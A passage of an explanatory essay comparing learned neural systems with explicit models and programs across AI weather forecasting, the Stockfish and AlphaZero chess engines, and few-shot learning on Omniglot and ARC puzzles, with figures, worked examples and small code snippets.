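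GenCast did significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 2019 on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). Nature Asia gives 97.2% for the version published in *Nature* in 2024. Each GenCast forecast took about eight minutes on one specialised chip. The 2019 ensemble's grid boxes were twice as wide as those ECMWF has used since 2023, so the result doesn't settle how the two approaches compare today.

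ECMWF now runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system, IFS. A version that makes single forecasts went into operation on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that this version beat the physics-based forecasts for the vast majority of variables and lead times. ECMWF (2025) reports that an ensemble of 51 learned forecasts followed on 1 July and scored up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble, but did worse high in the atmosphere, for example on temperatures about 16 km up. A second version followed in 2026.

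Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, independently compared two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The learned ensembles were WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 17% better.

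The researchers also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, which shifts the average and adjusts the spread at each place according to past errors. The correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%, recovering much of the networks' lead. It is a simple, readable formula with only six adjustable numbers, but the researchers fitted it separately for about 350,000 places and ten lead times. That produced some 21 million numbers, far too many for a person to take in.

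### Record-breaking weather

A network with good average scores might still do badly on weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and defined cold and wind records in the same way. Over land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one place at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands.

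In a study published in *Science Advances* in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared three learned forecasters (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times. On all three kinds of record, HRES beat all three networks at almost every lead time. The networks' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped at the old record. HRES showed this tendency much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to its equations, which hold for temperatures that nobody has yet recorded.

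Part of the difference came from how Zhang and colleagues measured it. The three networks produce single forecasts, and training on average error pushes such forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. In the London example, a network would forecast 37°C every time, while a physics-based model would forecast 34°C on some days and 40°C on others. A test that includes only the days when it reached 40°C penalises the network each time, and leaves out the days when the physics-based model forecast 40°C and the temperature was 34°C. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, and also ran a test on events where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record. HRES still did better, though with far fewer events.

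Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, returned to the question with data from 2022. They counted both kinds of mistake for HRES and three networks, one of them a newer model called Aurora:

| Model | Heat records it missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Records forecast for each one that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
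| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES missed fewer records largely because it forecast so many. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES again did best. When they used a score that also counted false alarms, it did considerably worse than the networks at longer lead times. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, so it isn't neutral either. After they corrected every forecast for systematic errors, the models provided roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

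Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty because they give a probability for a record. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have the same trouble with records, since they train on the same history, but Wessel and colleagues found otherwise for heat. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction reduced these misses by about as much, but its probabilities added up to about 1.4 records for each one that occurred.

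These figures depend on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains roughly 796,000 heat records. ERA5 contains roughly 623,000, and only about 317,000 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and three days ahead the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the networks were ahead again, though by less. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead, and both learned ensembles missed about half the station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. The study covers one year and one variable.

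The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics-based ensemble predicted more accurately. Forecasters therefore now have good reason to prefer the network for predicting where a storm will land. The 2025 finding still matters for peak winds, but later evidence has largely reversed it for heat.

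### Networks inside the physics, and an equation for clouds

Some researchers keep the equations and replace only the approximate formulas. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) built NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses neural networks for clouds and other small-scale effects. They wrote the equation solver so that gradient descent could pass corrections back through it, which lets the networks learn from errors in the finished forecast instead of from separate data on clouds.

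NeuralGCM was competitive with purely learned models for forecasts of one to ten days, and with ECMWF's ensemble for one to fifteen days. With grid boxes 140 km wide, it could also simulate the climate for decades, and it produced realistic numbers of tropical cyclones. But Price and colleagues point out that its ensemble forecasts are an order of magnitude coarser than operational ones, and Wessel and colleagues had to leave it out of their main comparison because it doesn't forecast temperature near the ground. Kochkov and colleagues caution that it doesn't extrapolate to climates substantially different from today's, so keeping the equations for large-scale motion didn't remove that problem.

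The small-scale part can also be written as an explicit equation. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) took global simulations with grid boxes small enough to resolve storms and averaged the output over the much larger boxes of a climate model. They then used symbolic regression with physical constraints to find a formula for the share of each large box covered by cloud. The formula takes the place of a neural network, and they derived it directly from the simulation output rather than from a trained network.

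The cloud cover equation takes five inputs: humidity, its change with height, temperature, cloud water and cloud ice. It reached an R² of 0.94, comparable to neural networks on the same task. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) describes a version tuned inside the climate model ICON-A, with ten adjustable parameters. A neural network with the same five inputs and two layers of 64 units would have about 4,600 parameters.

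In a box at −16°C with no cloud ice, where humidity doesn't change with height, the tuned equation becomes:

cloud cover = 0.118 + 1.234h + 2.825h² − 1/(q/1.47 + 0.615)

Here h is the relative humidity minus 0.6025, and q is the cloud water in milligrams per kilogram of air. With 10 milligrams of cloud water, raising the humidity from 80% to 90% raises the cover from 34% to 60%. With no cloud water, the last term is −1.6, so the total is below zero even at 100% humidity and the sky is clear. In the full equation, another term adds cloud where humidity changes sharply with height, as it does at the top of a low cloud layer. A person can follow these steps and know what each part stands for. Grundner and colleagues also found that they could retune the equation for other realistic data with a few samples.

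This worked because cloud cover in a grid box depends mainly on a few local quantities. Nobody has found a comparably short formula that predicts the next global weather map from the current one, except the equations of motion, and a computer has to solve those box by box.

### What the networks owe to the equations

The formula for the planets predicted better than the network it came from because it described nearly everything that affected the orbits. The equations for the weather are also right, but computers can apply them only to boxes kilometres wide. Approximate formulas cover anything smaller, and their errors build up over the hundreds of time steps in a forecast. A learned forecaster can take a single twelve-hour step, and its training adjusts it to the combined effect of everything that happened in those hours, including processes the equations leave out.

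The physics-based model is still easier to understand piece by piece. Its developers can read each equation and know what each variable means, although nobody could follow a whole forecast by hand. A learned forecaster's inputs and outputs have clear meanings, but its weights don't. Developers can still guarantee a few things about its forecasts, as ECMWF does by building limits into AIFS so that it can't forecast negative rainfall.

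The networks get much of their skill from physics-based models. Like GenCast, AIFS was trained on ERA5 and starts each forecast from a physics-based analysis. The US weather agency NOAA has put into operation its own learned forecasters, which use less than a tenth of the computing power of conventional models. In *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, Jacobs quotes Daryl Kleist, a deputy director at NOAA, who credits much of their gain in skill to training on analysis data, most of which came from older physics-based models. This resembles distillation in reverse, from equations into a network. The network can still forecast better than the physics-based model, because an analysis includes observations of the actual weather, which correct that model's mistakes.

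ECMWF is testing whether networks can do without this help. It trained a version of AIFS directly on observations, with no reanalysis, and used it to reconstruct the world's weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that the reconstruction captured the large weather patterns and came close to ERA5 on upper-level winds. But it was coarse, with points about 112 km apart, its dry regions were too humid, and its hurricanes were too weak. In November 2026 ECMWF announced that it was starting to make real-time forecasts directly from observations, but it still regards ERA5 and its successor, ERA6, as the trusted source of training data.

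## Chess engines: a hand-written evaluation replaced by a network

Chess programmers spent decades turning human advice about good play into code, because they had no equivalent of the equations that weather forecasters started with. Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any person, relied on such code alone to score positions until 2020. Its developers added a small neural network that year and deleted the hand-written scoring code in 2023. They measured the effect of each step on playing strength over tens of thousands of games.

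### Search and evaluation

A chess program has two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries out sequences of moves by both sides. It can't follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it stops somewhere, and the evaluation scores the position it has reached. In the position below, White's pieces are in capitals (K for king, R for rook, P for pawn) and Black's are in lowercase (n for knight).

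```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  n . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . r . . . P P P
1  . . . R . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

A toy evaluation might count 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 5 for a rook. It might add 0.05 for every square a rook or knight can move to, and 0.25 for a rook on a column without pawns.

| Term | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
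| Material | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 |
| Squares the pieces can reach | 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 | 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 |
| Rook on a column without pawns | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 8.85 | 12.05 |

White is 3.2 points behind, almost entirely because Black has an extra knight. Suppose White moves its rook to d5 to attack that knight. The rook can now reach 14 squares, so White's deficit shrinks to 3.1. But Black answers by moving its rook to b1, giving check. White's own pawns trap the king, so White can only block by moving its rook to d1. Black takes that rook, which is checkmate.

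A search that looks a few moves ahead finds this. It also finds that White can instead give checkmate by moving the rook to d8, so White is winning a position that the evaluation scores as lost. Once the search has found Black's winning reply to d5, it can reject d5 without examining Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time.

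### Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero

Real hand-written evaluations had the same form as the toy one, with many more terms. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation, including material, king safety, threats, mobility, control of space, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. A person could look up what each component contributed to a score.

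Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also had a hand-designed evaluation, much of it built into special chips. The last row of the toy table gives a rook credit only if its column is already free of pawns, but good players also value a column that an exchange of pawns could open. Deep Blue's chips had a feature for these "potentially open files". *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes writing such features as tedious trial and error, because strong players often can't turn "you just don't play like that" into a formula.

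AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, had no hand-written evaluation features. It started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a score and a set of promising moves. A search uses these to decide which lines to extend. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, and volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design. Leela's network is so large that it needs a graphics processor, and Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish does.

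AlphaZero's network contains much of what people wrote into older chess programs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched it for human chess concepts, including Stockfish 8's component scores. They found many strong matches, which emerged during training even though AlphaZero never saw a human game.

### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

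Leela's approach would have been too slow for Stockfish, which gets much of its strength from examining enormous numbers of positions on ordinary processors. Stockfish instead adopted NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. NNUE is fast enough because its largest layer hardly needs recalculating after a move.

Each input to the network is either on or off, and stands for a fact such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". Each unit in the first layer adds up its weights for the inputs that are on. With thirty pieces besides the kings, each unit needs thirty additions. But if the knight moves from f3 to e5, only one input switches off and one switches on. Suppose a unit's total was 3.2, and its weights are 0.4 for the knight on f3 and 0.7 for the knight on e5. The new total is 3.2 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 3.5, which takes one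 subtraction and one addition. Moving a king changes every input that mentions its square, so those totals must be recalculated, but most moves in a search aren't king moves. The remaining layers are small enough to calculate in full each time.

The network still halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine, but it evaluated each one more accurately. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* gives the new speed as more than 50 million positions a second. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the developers trained the network to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation would give after a search of moderate depth. The network could therefore produce in one evaluation roughly the score that the old code needed a search to find. Like the weather networks that learned from physics-based models, it first learned from the explicit system it would replace.

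Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. A player 100 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests from August 2020 between a version with the network and one with the hand-written evaluation. In the first, of 60,000 games, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543. It scored 63%, a gain of 93 points. In the second test, which used longer games and more processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

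At first the developers kept both evaluations. The network scored balanced positions, and the faster hand-written code scored those where one side had much more material. Using both added about another 20 Elo points, according to *Neural Networks for Chess*. Stockfish 12, the first release with a network, came out the same year. It was 130 Elo points stronger than version 11, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

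The hand-written code lasted another three years. By 2023 it scored only positions that were nearly decided, and its developers had stopped working on it. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the code made up about a quarter of the program and had not led to the hoped-for improvements in the network or the search. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's Elo rating by 1.7 to 2.4 points.

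That small loss measures only the last function the hand-written code still performed. For the whole evaluation, the project's wiki, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, gives a difference of about 250 Elo points, which means the version with the network would score about 81% against the version without it.

| Release | Evaluation | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | network, plus hand-written code | about 130 over version 11 |
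| Stockfish 16 (2023) | network trained on Leela's data, plus hand-written code | up to 50 over version 15 |
| Stockfish 16.1 (2024) | two networks, no hand-written code | up to 27 over version 16 |
| Stockfish 17 (2024) | networks only | up to 46 over version 16 |
| Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | networks only | up to 20 over version 17 |
| Stockfish 18 (2026) | networks only, with new inputs for threatened pieces | up to 46 over version 17 |

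These gains overlap and include improvements to the search, so we can't add them up or credit them entirely to the networks. They do show that the program kept improving after the hand-written evaluation was removed.

Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Its developers can now train its network on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela, whose large, slow network has replaced the hand-written code as the source of training scores. People still contribute chess knowledge. The new inputs mark which pieces are under threat, and threats were also part of the old evaluation.

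The search is still ordinary code that programmers write and revise, so the finished system combines code with a neural network. In the earlier version, people could read both the search and the evaluation, and some users regretted losing this. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one argued that players could discover interesting patterns by comparing the network's score with the terms of the old evaluation, and said that many grandmasters he knew found this very useful.

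### Lines of play as explanations

In *Limits to Legibility*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit contrasts AlphaGo's readable search with its unreadable judgement. He compares the network's judgement to a feeling that comes from a huge number of games, and nobody can trace it back to particular games. The contrast applies equally to today's chess programs.

How much a line of play explains depends on where it ends. "If the rook goes to d5, Black gives check on b1 and mates two moves later" is a complete reason for rejecting the move, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm it. But most lines in a real game stop at a quiet position that the network scores at, say, 0.4 in White's favour. A person can follow every move and still have to trust the 0.4. Before 2020, a Stockfish user could at least break such a score down into king safety, mobility and other terms.

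Kulveit also warns against explanations constructed to support a conclusion already reached. A programmer could easily modify AlphaGo to pick out a few continuations that agree with the network's score. These might convince a person while giving them only a superficial idea of why the program preferred the position. He thinks people do the same when they reach a conclusion by trained intuition and then produce an argument for it. Refuting the argument doesn't change their minds, because it wasn't why they reached the conclusion.

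Kulveit also doesn't think we should always insist on explicit reasons. A Go master who had to play only the moves he could best justify would play much worse, and so would AlphaGo if its programmers shifted computing time from the network to the search. Kulveit would accept an unexplained judgement from a source with a good record, if we know what experience the judgement is based on. Stockfish meets both conditions, since its developers publish its results and describe its training data.

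An engine with a good record can still make individual mistakes, but people can look for them without reading the network. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) does this using facts about chess that any amateur can confirm. For example, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. We can see from the toy evaluation's three terms that it passes this test, but the researchers had to run Leela to find out whether it does.

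The researchers rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The scores for the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. When the researchers played that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Such tests can prove that some scores are wrong, but not that the scores are right.

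### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues find concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that people lack and teach them to some of the best players in the world.

The researchers worked mostly with one layer of AlphaZero's network, which represents a position as 16,384 numbers. They defined a concept as a weighted sum that uses as few of these numbers as possible. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and compared the line of play the program chose with lines it rejected. For each concept, they calculated weights that made the sum higher at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the rejected lines. Such a sum might capture something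 AlphaZero was aiming for.

Most of these sums did not give useful concepts. To find the ones that did, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if this training improved its moves in the other positions more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. The search for a suitable earlier version alone ruled out 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from grandmasters' games accounted for them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did.

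The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had been one of McGrath's co-authors, so he already knew AlphaZero's play well. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the lines it had calculated. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts, where the right answer was the move AlphaZero would play. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept each puzzle belonged to.

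| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight four moves later. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept behind this puzzle at first, and two of four new ones after studying it.

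The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is thin. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but its counts imply at least 0.3 if we treat the thirteen concepts as the sample. Even then, the gain is probably not due to chance, but its cause is harder to establish. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think top players are less prone to this. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero included a comparison with training on random positions. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have helped to settle the question, but there was none.

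Even if the players did learn the concepts, AlphaZero became only slightly more understandable. The method doesn't describe concepts in words, and Schut and colleagues say that their own descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. One of these, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", wouldn't tell a player what to do. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess pupils usually do, and gained better intuition. In Kulveit's terms, some skill passed from one black box to another. That helps a player, but it wouldn't let anyone check AlphaZero's next score.

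The lessons also consisted of selected lines of play, the kind of explanation Kulveit distrusts. Testing players on new puzzles was a reasonable safeguard, because a player who found the lines convincing but learned nothing from them would have done no better.

### Endgame tables

When few pieces are left, a chess program can look up the result in an endgame table, so it needs neither a network nor a hand-written evaluation. The table lists every possible position with those pieces and whether each is won, drawn or lost.

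A computer builds the table backwards from checkmate. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook, and Black has only a king.

1. With the rook on h8 and Black's king on b8, Black is in checkmate. The computer marks this position as lost for Black.
2. With the rook on h1 and White to move, White can reach that checkmate in one move. The computer marks this position as won for White.
3. With the rook still on h1, Black's king on a8 and Black to move, the only legal move is to b8. That leads to the position in step 2, so the computer marks this one as lost for Black too.

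The computer repeats this, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When it can't mark any more positions, the rest are draws. These tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and the full set takes many terabytes.

A person can understand any entry in an endgame table in the sense that it has a plain meaning, takes one step to look up, and can be checked against the entries one move away. But the table contains no reasons. A chess teacher can explain in a few sentences that a player with a king and rook wins by confining the enemy king with the rook, driving it to the edge of the board, and bringing up their own king to help. The table contains every winning move but not that plan. Some seven-piece positions take more than 500 moves to win,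 and nobody has turned the longest of those wins into a plan that a player could learn.

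## Learning from a few examples: handwritten characters and ARC puzzles

Stockfish's developers can train its network on more than 100 billion chess positions, but people often learn from far fewer examples. Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it in different handwriting. Researchers have compared machines with people at this kind of learning on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and on ARC, a series of puzzles with coloured grids. On both, systems that built explicit programs did better than neural networks at first, but the networks later caught up. The best program-writing systems for ARC now use a neural network to write the programs.

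### A character as a program for drawing it

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, and Bayesian program learning (BPL), which represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program lists the pen strokes, the simple movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins. A stroke can begin independently of earlier strokes, at the start or end of one, or somewhere along one.

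Take a character that looks like this:

```
#
#
####
#
#
```

One program for it is "draw a line straight down, then start halfway along that line and draw a short line to the right". BPL is given only the image, so it has to infer the program, and several programs would produce the same image. For example, a writer could draw the upper half of the upright line, then the lower half, then the bar. BPL scores each program by multiplying the probability that someone would invent a character with this program by the probability that the program would produce this image. It estimates the first probability from recordings of people's pen movements as they drew characters from a set of background alphabets.

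With some invented probabilities, the first part of the score might work out like this:

| | Two-stroke program | Three-stroke program |
|---|---|---|
| Having this many strokes | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Shapes of the strokes | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 |
| Where the later strokes begin | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.00001 |

The two programs reproduce the image equally well, so BPL assigns the two-stroke program a probability 60 times higher. Because BPL can't score every possible program this way, fast image-processing methods propose candidates, and BPL adjusts the most promising ones to fit the image better.

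To decide whether a new image shows the same character, BPL tries to redraw it with the program it has found, allowing for the ways handwriting varies. If the bar slants and sits a little lower, the program can still produce it. An L gets a low score because its bar begins at the end of the upright line, which is very unlikely under the program.

In the main test, people and machines saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, BPL 3.3%, a network built for comparing pairs of images 8.0%, and a standard image-recognition network 13.5%. BPL needed its structure to do this well, since its error rate rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues limited it to one stroke per character.

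BPL could use the same programs to draw. Judges saw nine people's drawings of a new character next to nine by BPL, and had to say which set came from the machine. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person can also read a BPL program and see its strokes and their order. But when judges watched films of characters being drawn, they identified BPL 59% of the time, so its stroke order was not always the one a person would choose.

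### How the networks caught up

Many researchers took up the recognition test, but often in an easier form. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) complained in *The Omniglot challenge* that most new networks had to tell apart characters from different alphabets, which differ more in style than characters from the same alphabet. When they retrained one of the best, a prototypical network, it was wrong 4.0% of the time on the easier test and 13.7% on the original.

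They also wanted machines to start with less experience. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, while the networks had trained on thirty or more. The table gives error rates on the original test after training on thirty alphabets and after training on five.

| System | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Standard image network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
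| Prototypical network (2019 retest) | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network (2021) | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| The same, with rotated characters added | 1.8% | 4.9% |

The last two rows come from *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021). Its network compares each part of one image with each part of the other. With thirty alphabets, it made fewer errors than BPL. It made none when the researchers also used the fact that each of the 20 test images showed a different character, which rules out many mistakes.

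With only five alphabets, the network's error rate was five times BPL's. Polis and Ilin nearly closed that gap by rotating every training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating each rotation as a new character. Lake and colleagues object to this practice because people don't need the extra characters. But the extra characters came from the same five alphabets, so they added only the designers' knowledge that a rotated character is a plausible new character, and no new handwriting. The knowledge built into BPL was much more specific.

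BPL also had recordings of pen movements, which most networks didn't, but these recordings don't guarantee a low error rate. Polis and Ilin trained a version of their network on pen paths instead of images, and its error rate was 14.5% with thirty alphabets and 55.3% with five. They think the image version did better because its first layers treat a shape the same way wherever it appears on the page.

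### A small ARC puzzle

BPL's designers knew that people make characters with pen strokes. François Chollet published ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) in 2019 as a test for which a system's designers can't know such things in advance, because every puzzle follows a different rule. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, usually three, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that children have by about the age of four, such as counting and what counts as an object.

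Here is a small puzzle in the same style, much easier than the real ones. 0 stands for black, 2 for red and 4 for yellow.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
0 2 0 0    0 2 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 4 0
0 0 0 0 -> 0 2 0 0    2 0 0 0 -> 2 0 0 0    4 0 0 0 -> ?
0 0 0 2    0 2 0 2    0 0 2 0    2 0 2 0    0 0 0 0
```

Each coloured cell runs down to the bottom of the grid, so the answer has the rows 0 0 4 0, 4 0 4 0 and 4 0 4 0. A short Python program expresses the rule by copying each cell's colour into the cell below if that one is black:

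```
def transform(grid):
    out = [row[:] for row in grid]
    for r in range(1, len(out)):
        for c in range(len(out[0])):
            if out[r][c] == 0:
                out[r][c] = out[r-1][c]
    return out
```

Another program could copy only red cells downwards. It would reproduce both examples but wrongly leave the yellow test grid unchanged. Since both programs fit the examples, a solver also needs some preference for general rules, like the preference for short formulas in the search for Newton's law.

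### Chollet's case for programs

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that people use two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by overall similarity, as when we recognise a beetle because it looks like other beetles. The other finds an exact structure that different things share, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job. He thinks neural networks are good at the first kind but almost incapable of the second.

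His example is sorting a list of numbers. A network needs a lot of data to learn to sort lists of five, still makes mistakes, and has to be retrained for lists of ten. A few lines of Python sort any list. Networks are better at recognising handwritten digits, where he estimates that a program of hand-written rules might need thousands of lines to reach 90% accuracy. He therefore wants systems that combine networks with programs.

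Chollet's evidence that larger networks alone wouldn't be enough came from ARC. Between 2019 and 2025, language models grew about 50,000-fold, but their scores on the original puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1) rose only from 0 to about 10%. Scores rose faster once systems began to search or train further while working on each puzzle. OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length in text, scored 76% in December 2024 at about $200 a puzzle, and 88% at over $20,000 a puzzle. Chollet counts o3's reasoning as a search for a program expressed in natural language.

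As with formulas, there are so many possible programs that blind search can find only very short ones. Chollet proposes using a neural network to guide the search, much as experience lets a programmer narrow the options to a handful before writing any code.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, combined a guide of this kind with a growing library of instructions. After solving a set of problems, it finds pieces that its programs share and adds them to the library as new instructions. If one program adds 1 to every number in a list and another doubles every number, the shared piece is "do something to every item". DreamCoder also trains a neural network on its solutions and on problems it makes up, so that the network learns which instructions suit which problem. The larger library makes programs shorter. With 20 instructions, there are 64 million sequences of length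 six. If adding one instruction shortens the solution to length three, there are only 9,261 sequences of that length to search.

### Writing a program or answering directly

A language model can attempt an ARC puzzle in two ways. It can write a program that reproduces the examples and run it on the test grid, which researchers call induction. It can also output the answer grid directly, which they call transduction.

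Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two approaches by training copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on the same puzzles. Some copies learned to write Python programs that solve the puzzles, and others learned to give the answers directly. People wrote solutions to 160 training puzzles, and larger language models mixed and altered these to produce as many as 400,000 new puzzles with solutions.

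| System | Solved of 400 public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Programs (20,000 candidates per puzzle) | 38.0% |
| Direct answers, with further training on each puzzle | 43.0% |
| Both | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

The combined system used the programs that reproduced all the examples, and took the direct answer if none did. That order makes sense because a program can be tested on the examples. About 9% of the programs that passed this test still gave the wrong final answer, for reasons like the red-only rule above.

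The scores imply that, of the 400 puzzles, programs solved at least 14% that direct answers missed, and direct answers solved at least 19% that programs missed. In an earlier, smaller experiment, each method missed most of the puzzles that the other solved. This difference wasn't due to chance, because models trained again from different random starting weights solved much the same puzzles as before. Programs were better at counting and at rules with several steps, while direct answers were better at judgements such as whether a shape is wider than it is tall. This matches the division that Chollet describes, although both methods used the same kind of network.

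*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, found the same pattern among the entrants. The best systems that used only one method scored about 40%, and all the top scores came from systems that combined methods. Li and colleagues concluded that better program search, or more training data for direct answers, was unlikely to achieve much more. Later results contradict the claim about program search.

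### Searching in Python, English and weights

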